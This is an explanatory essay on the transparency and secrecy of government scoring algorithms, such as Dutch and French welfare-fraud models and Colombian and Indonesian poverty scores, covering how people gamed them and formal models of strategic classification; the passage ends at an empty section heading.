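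In 2019 the economist Kim Bloomquist estimated audit rates by county and found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, while the ten least audited were mostly non-Black. But county figures couldn't show whether the IRS treated Black and other EITC claimants differently or just audited more people in places where many claimed the credit.

The Stanford researchers on the team got individual records only because the government gave them access. According to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI, this access followed an order President Biden signed on his first day in office requiring federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a similar study now depends more on the Treasury's willingness to cooperate.

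The team had a limited form of oversight access. The IRS told team members how it selects returns but did not let them publish details that might help people avoid an audit, and the Treasury reviewed the results before publication. The team could still report the gap and show that the choice of target was a major cause. Secrecy limited what it could say about the prediction model more, so it could offer only suggestive evidence that the IRS might reduce the gap by changing the model while still finding nearly as much in overclaimed credits.

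The IRS could make the gap easier to monitor by publishing audit rates for small areas each year, since the team got similar results using neighbourhoods alone. It would have to combine the smallest areas to protect people's privacy, which would make the estimates less precise. Tax cheats would learn very little from these figures about how to avoid an audit, because the agency says it doesn't use a taxpayer's location to select returns.

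## Welfare-fraud scores in the Netherlands and France

American law lets the IRS keep its audit rules secret. The Dutch government claimed it could do the same with a welfare-fraud system called SyRI, and in 2020 a court struck down the system's legal basis. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have since let outsiders examine their own fraud models, and in January 2026 the French family-benefits agency published the score it was using. All these welfare-fraud systems select people for investigation, and officials then decide about their benefits.

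### A secret model in a Hague court

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from municipalities, the tax administration, benefits agencies and other public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data it could use, including work, housing, debts and education. The risk model gave points for each suspicious sign, and more for rarer signs. If a case reached a fixed cut-off, government analysts examined it and could send a risk report to the agencies involved. The report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

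The government refused to reveal the signs of fraud it looked for because people could then change their behaviour. A few examples in the legislative record suggest that this fear was reasonable. One was a person who has several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. Someone who secretly traded in cars could rent garages further apart or register the cars in a cousin's name. In a 2005 project, before SyRI, officials compared welfare recipients' water use with what they said about their households. A person who only pretended to live in a flat could have left a tap running to raise the water use.

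But other examples were contradictions between two sets of records, such as a bank account that a welfare recipient reported to the tax office but not to the welfare office. A recipient who learned of this check could declare the account to both offices, which is what the government wants. She could also hide it from both, but that would mean lying to the tax office as well.

The claimants were civil-rights organisations, a council of benefit clients and two authors. The court agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology to fight it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if this is necessary and proportionate, and the court held that nobody could verify whether SyRI met that condition. People could hardly contest a risk report about themselves without knowing which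 facts had raised suspicion. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the model might have linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. Analysts checked the model's hits, but their method for making the final selection was also secret.

The judges knew little more than the public, because the government told them that the model was a simple decision tree but gave them no way to verify this. The fear that cheats will adapt is a reason to hide a model from benefit claimants, but hardly from a court. The Hague District Court held that the law needed to provide either insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it, which left room for some secrecy. It found neither, and noted that no independent body had to review a project in advance. According to Privacy First,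 one of the plaintiffs, the government did not appeal.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to pick about 1,000 people a year for investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, analysed the model after the city had stopped using it. According to its *Methodology*, Rotterdam handed over the code, the list of variables and eventually the trained model, but withheld the training data to protect people's privacy. The city sent charts of the data instead, and the reporters found the individual records, without names, accidentally left in the charts' code.

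The 315 inputs ranged from age and language to caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and each tree corrected errors made by the previous ones. Nobody could follow such a calculation by hand, so the reporters experimented with the model. They made one copy of the records in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, changed nothing else, and compared the scores. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data. They ran similar tests for the other inputs and for combinations of them.

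| Comparison | How much more often the model flags the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7, mostly because of other traits they shared. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the factor fell to 1.09.

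These figures show who the model flagged. The reporters could not check how often it was wrong, because they did not have the results of the past investigations. But the training data gave good reasons to distrust the model. Rotterdam had trained it on past investigations of roughly 12,700 people, a number inferred from the percentages that Lighthouse gives. About half of them had broken a rule, on purpose or by mistake, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, although age was by far the most important input and younger people got higher scores.

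Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a broken rule 21% of the time, checks based on the model would find one about 32% of the time, so about two in three would still find nothing. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city had written code to test for such bias but told Lighthouse that it had never used the code.

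A cheat with a copy of the model could run the same experiment as the reporters, changing one input at a time to see what lowers her score. Most of what she learned would be useless, because she can't change her age or the fact that she is a mother. She could pass the Dutch language requirement, which would lower her score considerably, but that takes long study and has nothing to do with whether she reports her income. She could also conceal a flatmate, but investigators look for this kind of lie, reportedly by counting toothbrushes on home visits.

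### A model that fits on a few pages

Amsterdam had used the fraud scorecard, a spreadsheet much simpler than Rotterdam's score. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities relied on it for two decades. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes it as random and prejudiced, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that it counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, which it hoped would be both readable and fair.

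Smart Check screened new applications for welfare and picked out those that an investigator should look at. It is an explainable boosting machine, a learned model whose prediction is a sum. For each feature the model has a curve, which gives the amount that each value of the feature adds to the score or takes away from it. Such a model can also include a few terms for pairs of features, in case the effect of one depends on the other:

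score = constant + f(assets) + g(addresses) + … + h(assets, addresses)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 1. Amsterdam sent applications with a risk above 0.56 to an investigator.

As in Rotterdam's model, the training procedure builds many small trees that correct one another's errors. But in this model each tree can use only one feature or one pair of features, so an engineer can add up all the trees that use only assets and draw the result as a single curve. In Rotterdam's model, a single tree could use several features, so the effect of a person's age depended on many other facts about her.

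In an invented example with a constant of zero, an applicant gets 0.4 for her assets, 0.3 for having three addresses on file, 0.1 for the combination of the two, and −0.3 because she has never received benefits. Her sum is 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.62, and the model flags her. With only one address on file, she would get −0.1 for it and nothing for the combination. Her sum would then be 0 and her risk 0.50, and the model would not flag her. An official could tell her that the number of addresses made the difference. Each part of the calculation has a plain meaning, as Lipton's standard of decomposability requires, and with only 15 features a patient person could do the whole sum.

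The city left out gender, nationality and postcodes, and it invited criticism early. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. In response, the city reduced the number of features and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

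### Smart Check and the caseworkers

The city tested its first model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
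| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam wanted the model to wrongly flag an equal share of each group, so that needless investigations would not fall more heavily on any one group. The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was unfair to them. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so by another common measure the model was unfair to Dutch applicants. When groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

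The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, while the model more often wrongly flagged men and people from outside the Netherlands.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite for applications that had been in order. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

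In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, a bias that now resembled the caseworkers' own. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

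The pilot was a poor way to settle this disagreement because, as Lighthouse points out, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no independent caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison. Still, in both accounts the city could not rule out discrimination. For that reason the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers without having corrected the bias it had measured in them.

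A readable model can therefore still not be good enough to use. None of Smart Check's 15 features was nationality or gender, so nobody could have found the bias just by reading the curves. The city found it by comparing flags with investigators' findings for each group. The curves also could not show that the 0.56 threshold was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

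Gaming is an unlikely cause of the poor results, because applicants who knew how to lower their scores would have made the model flag fewer people, not more. They also had few ways to lower their scores. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the public register of algorithms, says the model used data on addresses, housing, earlier benefits, income and assets. The city takes addresses from its own population register and knows whom it has paid before. An applicant could leave savings off her form, but that is one of the errors the city wants to find.

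### France publishes the score in use

The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, also initially withheld its 2018 score, which it used until the end of 2025, but it released the variables and weights of the 2010 and 2014 versions. According to Couturier's parliamentary question *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the agency calculated the score by adding up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converting the total into a risk between 0 and 1.

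Releasing only superseded versions lets outsiders look for unfair criteria without giving claimants the current weights. But it protects the current score only if the agency changes the score substantially between versions. In Rotterdam, 70% of the variables in the 2017–18 and 2020–21 models were the same. Outsiders also learn about a flaw only after the agency has replaced that version, when the people affected have already been investigated.

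On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code and weights of a new version of its score, which it had started using that month. Yet five days later it defended the secrecy of its code in court, according to *Mémoire en observations*, a filing by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh for the organisations suing the agency. By 28 January it had still not released the 2018 version, which the new one had replaced. A fear of gaming doesn't explain withholding the old version well, since nobody can game a score that the agency no longer uses.

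CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the new score as a logistic regression, which the agency chose because people can see the effect of each variable. It estimates the risk that a household has received more than €600 too much over six months. One formula, with 17 variables, covers the months before the agency began filling in claimants' income for them. Another, with 11, covers the months since. Each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed factor, and the filing lists those that raise the risk. These are some from the 11-variable formula:

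| Household characteristic | Factor |
|---|---|
| The claimant's partner is not working | 1.3 |
| A child over 19 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit of €150 to €250 a month | 2.0 |
| One change in entitlement to the minimum-income benefit in two years | 1.5 |
| Two or more such changes | 1.8 |
| Self-employment in the past two years | 1.8 |

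Suppose a family has a 20-year-old child, receives €900 a month in benefits, including €200 of in-work benefit, and has had one change in its entitlement to the minimum income. Its odds are 2.1 × 1.8 × 2.0 × 1.5, or about 11, times those of an otherwise identical household to which none of this applies. If the other household's risk is 1%, the family's is about 10%.

The €600 target explains part of this pattern. A household that gets less than €100 a month cannot have received €600 too much in six months, so the score inevitably singles out people who depend heavily on benefits. As with the American tax audits, whom the agency investigates depends largely on what it chooses to look for.

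### The agency's defence and the lawsuit

CNAF says that, to limit the risk of discrimination, it excluded nationality, gender, address, past investigations and use of its website, but that it could not avoid using people's economic situation. It also plays down the score's role, saying that the score selected fewer than 1% of the agency's 31.5 million checks in 2024 and that staff can take other information into account. But most of those checks are automatic comparisons of data. The score selected roughly 160,000, or 6.5%, of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out on documents or in person.

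The organisations reply that staff work from lists ranked by score. They rely on the EU court's SCHUFA ruling of 2023, which treated a decisive credit score as a decision in itself. If the French court accepts the comparison, it would not matter that an official formally opens each investigation.

They also submitted an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which found that single mothers, families with children and households with a claimant or partner from outside the EU were over-represented among the highest 5% of scores, although the formula contains neither gender nor nationality. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. It told the court that the score concerns poorer households more than richer ones by design, and that random selection would put pressure on different groups. The over-representation doesn't show that the score is wrong about these families,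 since they may receive more overpayments. But the agency still has to justify the extra investigations of those who have received none.

Fifteen organisations brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. They want a ban on the score, and the French ombudsman has supported their claim of discrimination. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group and the first claimant, welcomed the publication of the code but said transparency alone was not enough. According to its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), written arguments were to close at the end of January, and the organisations expected a hearing in the spring.

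### What a French claimant could do with the weights

Most of the published factors would be hard for a cheat to exploit. A mother could lower her score by giving up the in-work benefit, but she would lose money every month to avoid a check that may never happen. She could claim that her 20-year-old son had moved out, but that would be a new false statement and could change what she is entitled to. A self-employed person who hid the work would be committing the kind of fraud the agency looks for.

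One variable is easier to manipulate. Since March 2025 claimants have received declarations with their income already filled in, and the score depends partly on how often, and by how much, they lower the figures. Someone who wants to hide income now knows to make fewer and smaller corrections. This limits how much she can hide, so the variable remains useful even when people know about it. But an honest claimant whose pre-filled income is too high has also learned that correcting it may look suspicious. If she leaves the mistake to avoid an investigation, she may receive less than she is due.

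It is too early to say whether publication has led to gaming. CNAF detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before, but both figures predate the new score. Even the 2026 total would be weak evidence either way, because most checks don't depend on the score.

According to the record of a working-group discussion published by CNAF (2025), the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing people at random. Random selection is easy to understand, and claimants can't lower their chance of being selected by changing their declarations. But more investigations would find nothing. On Rotterdam's figures, 100 random checks would find about 21 broken rules, compared with about 32 for 100 chosen by the model. CNAF already makes some random checks, and it could also use them to find out whether claimants have learned to game the published score, as the IRS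 can with its random audits.

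## Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

The Dutch and French agencies could compare a claimant's answers with tax, housing and benefit records. Governments of poorer countries often have few such records, because many people work on farms or in informal jobs and their income isn't officially recorded. Many of these governments use a proxy-means test, which predicts a household's income from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the type of roof, the family's schooling and whether the family owns a refrigerator. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Every few years the government sends interviewers from door to door, puts the answers through a formula based on survey data, and offers aid to households whose predicted income is below a cut-off.

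The questions are public, since millions of people have to answer them, but governments almost always keep the formula secret. In the late 1990s, the local officials who ran Colombia's system learned its formula.

### A cluster just below 47 points

Colombia's poverty score is called Sisbén, after the Spanish for "system for identifying potential beneficiaries". Municipalities used the first version from 1994 to 2003. It scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 using their answers about utilities, housing, education, family make-up and income. An urban family with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and scoring software, but municipalities decided when to hold the interviews and entered the answers.

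In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years they found no clear jump in the scores at the cut-off of 47, but the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, so a mayor could please voters by holding more interviews. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 there were many more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and this gap grew in later years.

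Such a cluster suggests gaming because 47 has no significance outside the programme. Families with 46 and 48 points live in much the same way, so the two groups should be about the same size. Camacho and Conover measured the cluster in each municipality by taking the share of interviews with scores in the three points below the cut-off, subtracting the share in the three points above it, and dividing by three. For example, if 15% of a town's scores fell just below the cut-off and 6% just above, the result would be 3 percentage points. In a town where nobody cheated, it should be close to zero.

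They also checked whether something other than cheating could explain the jump in scores just below 47. To see whether the formula itself produced it, they counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there. To see whether Colombia's 1999 recession had produced it by making many families poorer, they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits to gain, and again found no jump. The mix of neighbourhoods that municipalities visited hardly changed, which suggests that the jump did not come from municipalities getting better at finding poor families.

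It is less certain how much of the cheating resulted from disclosure. Over the same years, people learned that they needed a low score, not just an interview, so officials had more reason to lower scores as well as an easier way to do it. The study had no comparison group of municipalities without the formula, so it can't fully separate these two causes.

### Who changed the answers

Families can lie to the interviewer, interviewers can sell favourable answers, and officials can alter the forms afterwards. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed other people's children, but their strongest evidence points to manipulation in municipal offices.

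They recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers before the software calculated the score. The cheating was cruder in four municipalities, which had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below the cut-off. In 720 municipalities, some of the income figures didn't match, possibly because someone had entered the wrong minimum wage. The formula measured income in multiples of the minimum wage, so entering too high a wage would make everyone look poorer, but this could also have been an honest mistake.

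Camacho and Conover then looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four parts of the score. Where this was unusually common, they marked the records as suspicious. These records covered about 415,000 people, and 97% of them had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled their forms. The families could hardly have arranged this themselves, so somebody in the office had probably found a set of answers that gave a qualifying score and copied it.

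The test for clustering would have missed these 45,000 people, because 31 is well below the cut-off. It detects only cheats who lower a score just enough to get under the cut-off, so a smooth distribution there doesn't prove that nobody falsified the records.

By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. Camacho and Conover estimate the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. The suspicious near-copies make up at most 14% of the three million, so the evidence about who changed the other scores is less direct.

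Some of the cluster comes from elections. In the six months before a mayoral election, it was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. A one standard deviation increase in closeness went with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the size of the cluster. This modest effect did not appear in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Families lying on their own would want health insurance in any year, so the timing suggests that politicians were involved. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another post later. The cluster was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, where officials may have been more afraid of getting caught.

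In this kind of gaming, the person whose score improves may not know that anyone changed it. She gets insurance, and the official hopes for her vote. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of these families may have needed the help, in which case the false answers corrected a mistake in the score, but an official who chooses people for their votes has no particular reason to choose the poorest.

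### Secrecy in the later versions

Colombia introduced a second version from 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. This version left out income, which is easy to understate, and gave the most weight to the official rating of the family's neighbourhood. The government also limited interviews before elections in some municipalities. A 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes judged the second version more robust than the first, but gave no estimate of how much cheating remained. People could guess without seeing the formula that a lower neighbourhood rating would help them, and they soon began asking officials to record one.

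The third version, in use from 2011, dropped the neighbourhood rating. A government policy paper, CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), charts the weights of all 27 variables but replaces their names with labels such as "Health 1". The chart lets outsiders see a serious weakness, that eight variables carry more than half of the weight, without showing cheats which variables those are.

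Municipal offices could calculate a provisional score before the national planning department published the official one. According to CONPES, this gave staff and applicants another way to identify the changes that lowered a score. They could learn what mattered without seeing the formula, much as the reporters did with Rotterdam's fraud model.

CONPES gives some examples of suspicious records:

| What the record contained | Score without it | Score with it |
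|---|---|---|
| A family that had lived in a house now reported living in one room | 12 | 5.1 |
| One person's schooling fell from secondary to primary, and the household gained members | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| A woman who had died over a year earlier was still listed | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The first family may have moved, but nobody loses a secondary education, so the second record must have been wrong before or after the change. All of these scores are below 23, the lowest cut-off the paper lists for the 14 largest cities, so the families may have gained nothing from the changes.

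The database as a whole also looked suspicious. One type of dwelling accounted for at most 7% of homes in national surveys but 24% to 43% of homes in the Sisbén records, depending on the area. Poor families are more likely to register, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of people with scores below 30 grew by an average of 13% a year, while national poverty fell.

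In 2016, the records of 74% of the people in the database still dated from 2009 to 2011. People in focus groups thought that a job or a new household appliance would raise their score and end their benefits, so they had a reason not to report such improvements. Keeping the weights secret may have made this worse, because families couldn't tell which improvements were safe to report.

The fourth version, which took effect in 2021, relies more on checking the answers. CONPES planned to keep all the data in one national database so that municipalities could no longer calculate provisional scores. It also planned clearer penalties for false information and surprise visits to households with inconsistent records. Pabón (2022), a senior official of the planning department, adds in the presentation *Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios de Programas Sociales* that interviewers now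 enter answers on mobile devices, scan identity documents and record where each home is. The department compares the answers with other government records.

The new formula predicts income as well as living standards, and it sorts households into groups from A, extreme poverty, to D, neither poor nor vulnerable. Alcaldía de Cúcuta's *Sisbén Abecé* (2025), a city guide for residents, lists education, employment, health and housing among the factors. Pabón says that using many variables has removed the old weakness of a few dominating the score, and that, of the methods the department tested, this one made the fewest mistakes about who is poor. But the department calibrated the formula on a household survey that doesn't decide anyone's benefits, so its accuracy on that survey can't show whether it resists gaming. The early tests of SCHUFA's score had the same limitation. Citizens can look up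 their records online, which helps them correct mistakes that count against them, but they have little reason to report mistakes in their favour.

### Televisions and SIM cards in Indonesia

A poverty score might also lead people to change how they live. If owning a phone or a proper toilet counts against a family, the family may go without. Similarly, when the government taxed windows as a sign of wealth in England and Scotland in the 18th and 19th centuries, people boarded them up. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether Indonesia's poverty score had this effect.

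Researchers worked with the Indonesian government on its 2015 census of poorer households, which covered 25 million households (92 million people). Each of the country's 34 provinces was randomly assigned two extra questions. The first was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the second about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that it would use the census to choose who got aid, but it didn't reveal the formula. The formula ignored the extra questions, but households had good reason to think those questions counted. They also had good reason to expect them again, because the 2015 census had repeated 26 of the 29 questions about possessions from the previous one.

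About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households in all provinces about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points, or 15%, less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. About 11% of households reported owning one. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

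To find out whether people had really bought fewer televisions, the researchers obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90% of the market for large flat screens. Sales would have had to fall by 61% in those few months to explain the drop in reported ownership. They did not fall, and the researchers' preferred analysis ruled out a decline of more than about 4%. The researchers concluded that false or incomplete reports accounted for at least 96% of the drop.

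Phone companies' records showed no clear fall in SIM cards either. This estimate is rough because it compares only 34 provinces, but households also reported as many SIM cards as before, in a survey large enough to rule out a drop of more than 3%.

The researchers suggest that people might have concealed televisions and not the other items partly because televisions are easier to hide. A family can put a cloth over a television when the interviewer arrives, but she will probably see the rooms and the toilet. Televisions were also a sign of wealth, while most families had SIM cards. If the formula had counted these items, denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of aid by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

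The survey did not affect who received aid, so people who hid a television gained nothing. They may have confused the survey with the census or feared that the government would combine the two. Their false answers still did some harm, because Indonesia uses this survey to calculate its poverty rates. By March 2017, a year later, the difference in reported televisions had disappeared. The experiment could not measure lies in the census itself, because the government had asked about televisions only in some provinces.

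### Why Colombia's problem was larger

Colombian officials controlled the forms and knew the formula and the cut-off, so they could choose answers certain to bring a family below 47 points and make it eligible for insurance. Indonesian households knew the questions but could only guess the weights, and the government didn't use the new list of beneficiaries until early 2017. A family could hide a television during the interview with almost no trouble, but giving it up in 2015 would have meant losing it at once for an uncertain benefit more than a year later.

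Both studies found false records, but only the Indonesian one measured whether people also changed what they bought. The Indonesian study was not designed to detect officials altering forms, as happened in Colombia, so it doesn't rule out the same problem in Indonesia. In Colombia, scores now determine benefits less directly. According to El Cronista's *Cómo actualizar el Sisbén en 2026*, each social programme makes its own final decision about whom to help, so a low classification doesn't guarantee a payment.

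The Indonesian result also depends on secrecy. People did not stop buying televisions when they suspected, but did not know, that owning one would count against them. Banerjee and colleagues point out that simpler rules may affect behaviour more. The charity GiveDirectly, for example, originally chose households by whether they had a thatched roof. A family that knew this rule could work out exactly how much aid it would lose by installing a metal roof, and might well keep the thatch. To find out how people respond to a rule they know, researchers have to tell them the rule, as they did in an experiment in Kenya.

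## Models of secrecy: when hiding the rule helps

Colombia hid its second poverty formula after municipal officials had learned to game the first. Researchers have used formal models to study when hiding a rule improves an institution's decisions, and who is worse off as a result. Most of these models belong to strategic classification, the study of rules whose subjects can change their features in response, with some effort or expense.

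Hardt and colleagues described the problem as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule, and then each person decides whether to change her features. If acceptance is worth 1 to her, a person with features x picks the new features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. In other words, she makes the cheapest change that gets her in, as long as it costs less than getting in is worth. The change doesn't make her any better qualified, so it is gaming in the strict sense. The institution knows the costs and can work out how people would respond to any rule, so it publishes the rule that will be most accurate once they have responded.

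### A higher bar for everyone

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with a single feature, a score from 1 to 100. Applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50. Each point an applicant adds to her score reduces her net gain by a third of the value of acceptance, so she will add two points but not three, which would leave her with no gain.

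Suppose there is one applicant at each score. If the institution publishes a cut-off of 50, the applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores and get in. If it publishes 52 instead, the applicant at 49 needs three points and gives up. The applicants at 50 and 51 still raise their scores to reach the new cut-off, so the institution makes no mistakes.

But those two applicants have spent two thirds and one third of the value of a place that they would have got for nothing if nobody gamed. Braverman and Garg call this spending by qualified people the cost of strategy. The institution doesn't bear it, so an institution that cares only about accuracy has no reason to look for a rule that spares them. The burden is also heavier for people who find it harder to raise their scores. If the applicant at 50 can't afford a tutor and each point costs her 0.6, reaching 52 would cost her 1.2, which is more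 than the place is worth. She therefore stays at 50, and the institution refuses her although she is qualified.

The best rule is harder to find when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as with books, where going from 50 to 100 means buying 50 more. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In a test on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right. They had to make up those costs, whereas the researchers in Kenya later measured them.

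### Guessing a secret cut-off

If applicants did nothing in response to a secret rule, the institution in the example could use a cut-off of 50, make no mistakes and cause nobody any expense. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) make this assumption in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*. They measure the effect of transparency by dividing the institution's error under a public rule, to which people respond, by its error under a secret one, to which they don't. By this measure, openness can never make the institution more accurate.

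People respond to rules even when the rules are secret. American borrowers who don't know FICO's formula still pay down their credit cards before applying for a loan. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) therefore assumed that people look at other people's features and results, guess the rule and respond to their guess. They defined the price of opacity as the institution's error rate when people respond to their guesses, minus its error rate when people respond to the published rule. Secrecy therefore makes the institution more accurate only when the price is negative.

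Suppose the institution in the example keeps its cut-off at 52 but no longer tells anyone.

| Cut-off that applicants expect | Applicants who raise their scores | Qualified applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (correct) | 50 and 51 | none |
| 50 | 48 and 49 | 50 and 51 |
| 53 | 51 and 52 | 50 |
| 54 | 52 and 53 | 50 and 51 |

With any wrong guess in the table, whether too low or too high, the institution loses one or two good applicants out of 100, so the price of opacity is one or two percentage points. The institution raised its cutoff because it expected the applicants at 50 and 51 to raise their scores enough to pass, and now they don't know that they have to.

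Secrecy can also reduce an institution's errors. Suppose an institution sets a cut-off of 50 without accounting for gaming. If it publishes the cut-off, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores and get in. If it keeps the cut-off secret and everyone expects 52, those two give up, the applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores needlessly, and the institution makes no mistakes. Secrecy can therefore make a rule more accurate if it was designed without gaming in mind, although it can make a rule designed to withstand gaming less accurate.

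People who change their features stop as soon as they think they have done enough, so they bunch together at the cut-off they expect, much as Colombian scores bunched just below 47. Even if their guess is only one point too low, the whole group falls short of the real cut-off.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose results it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Each changed result either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, and there can't be more corrections than there were mistakes. For example, if the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the results of 12%, at most 5% are corrections and at least 7% are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least two percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues also showed that everyone whose result changes would have got in under the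 published rule but is refused under the secret one. Under the published rule, everyone for whom reaching the cut-off is worthwhile does so, and a wrong guess can't get anyone else in.

They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. When simulated borrowers had only a few examples to learn from, secrecy raised the error rate of a rule trained to withstand gaming by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, far more than any borrower is likely to see, the increase was still about 4 points. The simulations treated the platform's own risk ratings as the correct answers, so they don't show how many real loans would have gone unpaid.

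Much of the harm fell on good applicants. When borrowers had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones lost a loan that they would have got under the published rule. Prosper's data also recorded who knew whom, so the researchers could let each borrower learn from her own contacts. One woman had seen all but one of her contacts rejected, so she badly misjudged the rule and changed her features in ways that lost her a loan she would otherwise have got. Borrowers with many accepted and many rejected contacts guessed the rule better. A secret rule can therefore favour people for having well-informed friends, which is unrelated to whether they will repay a loan.

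### Many rounds of decisions

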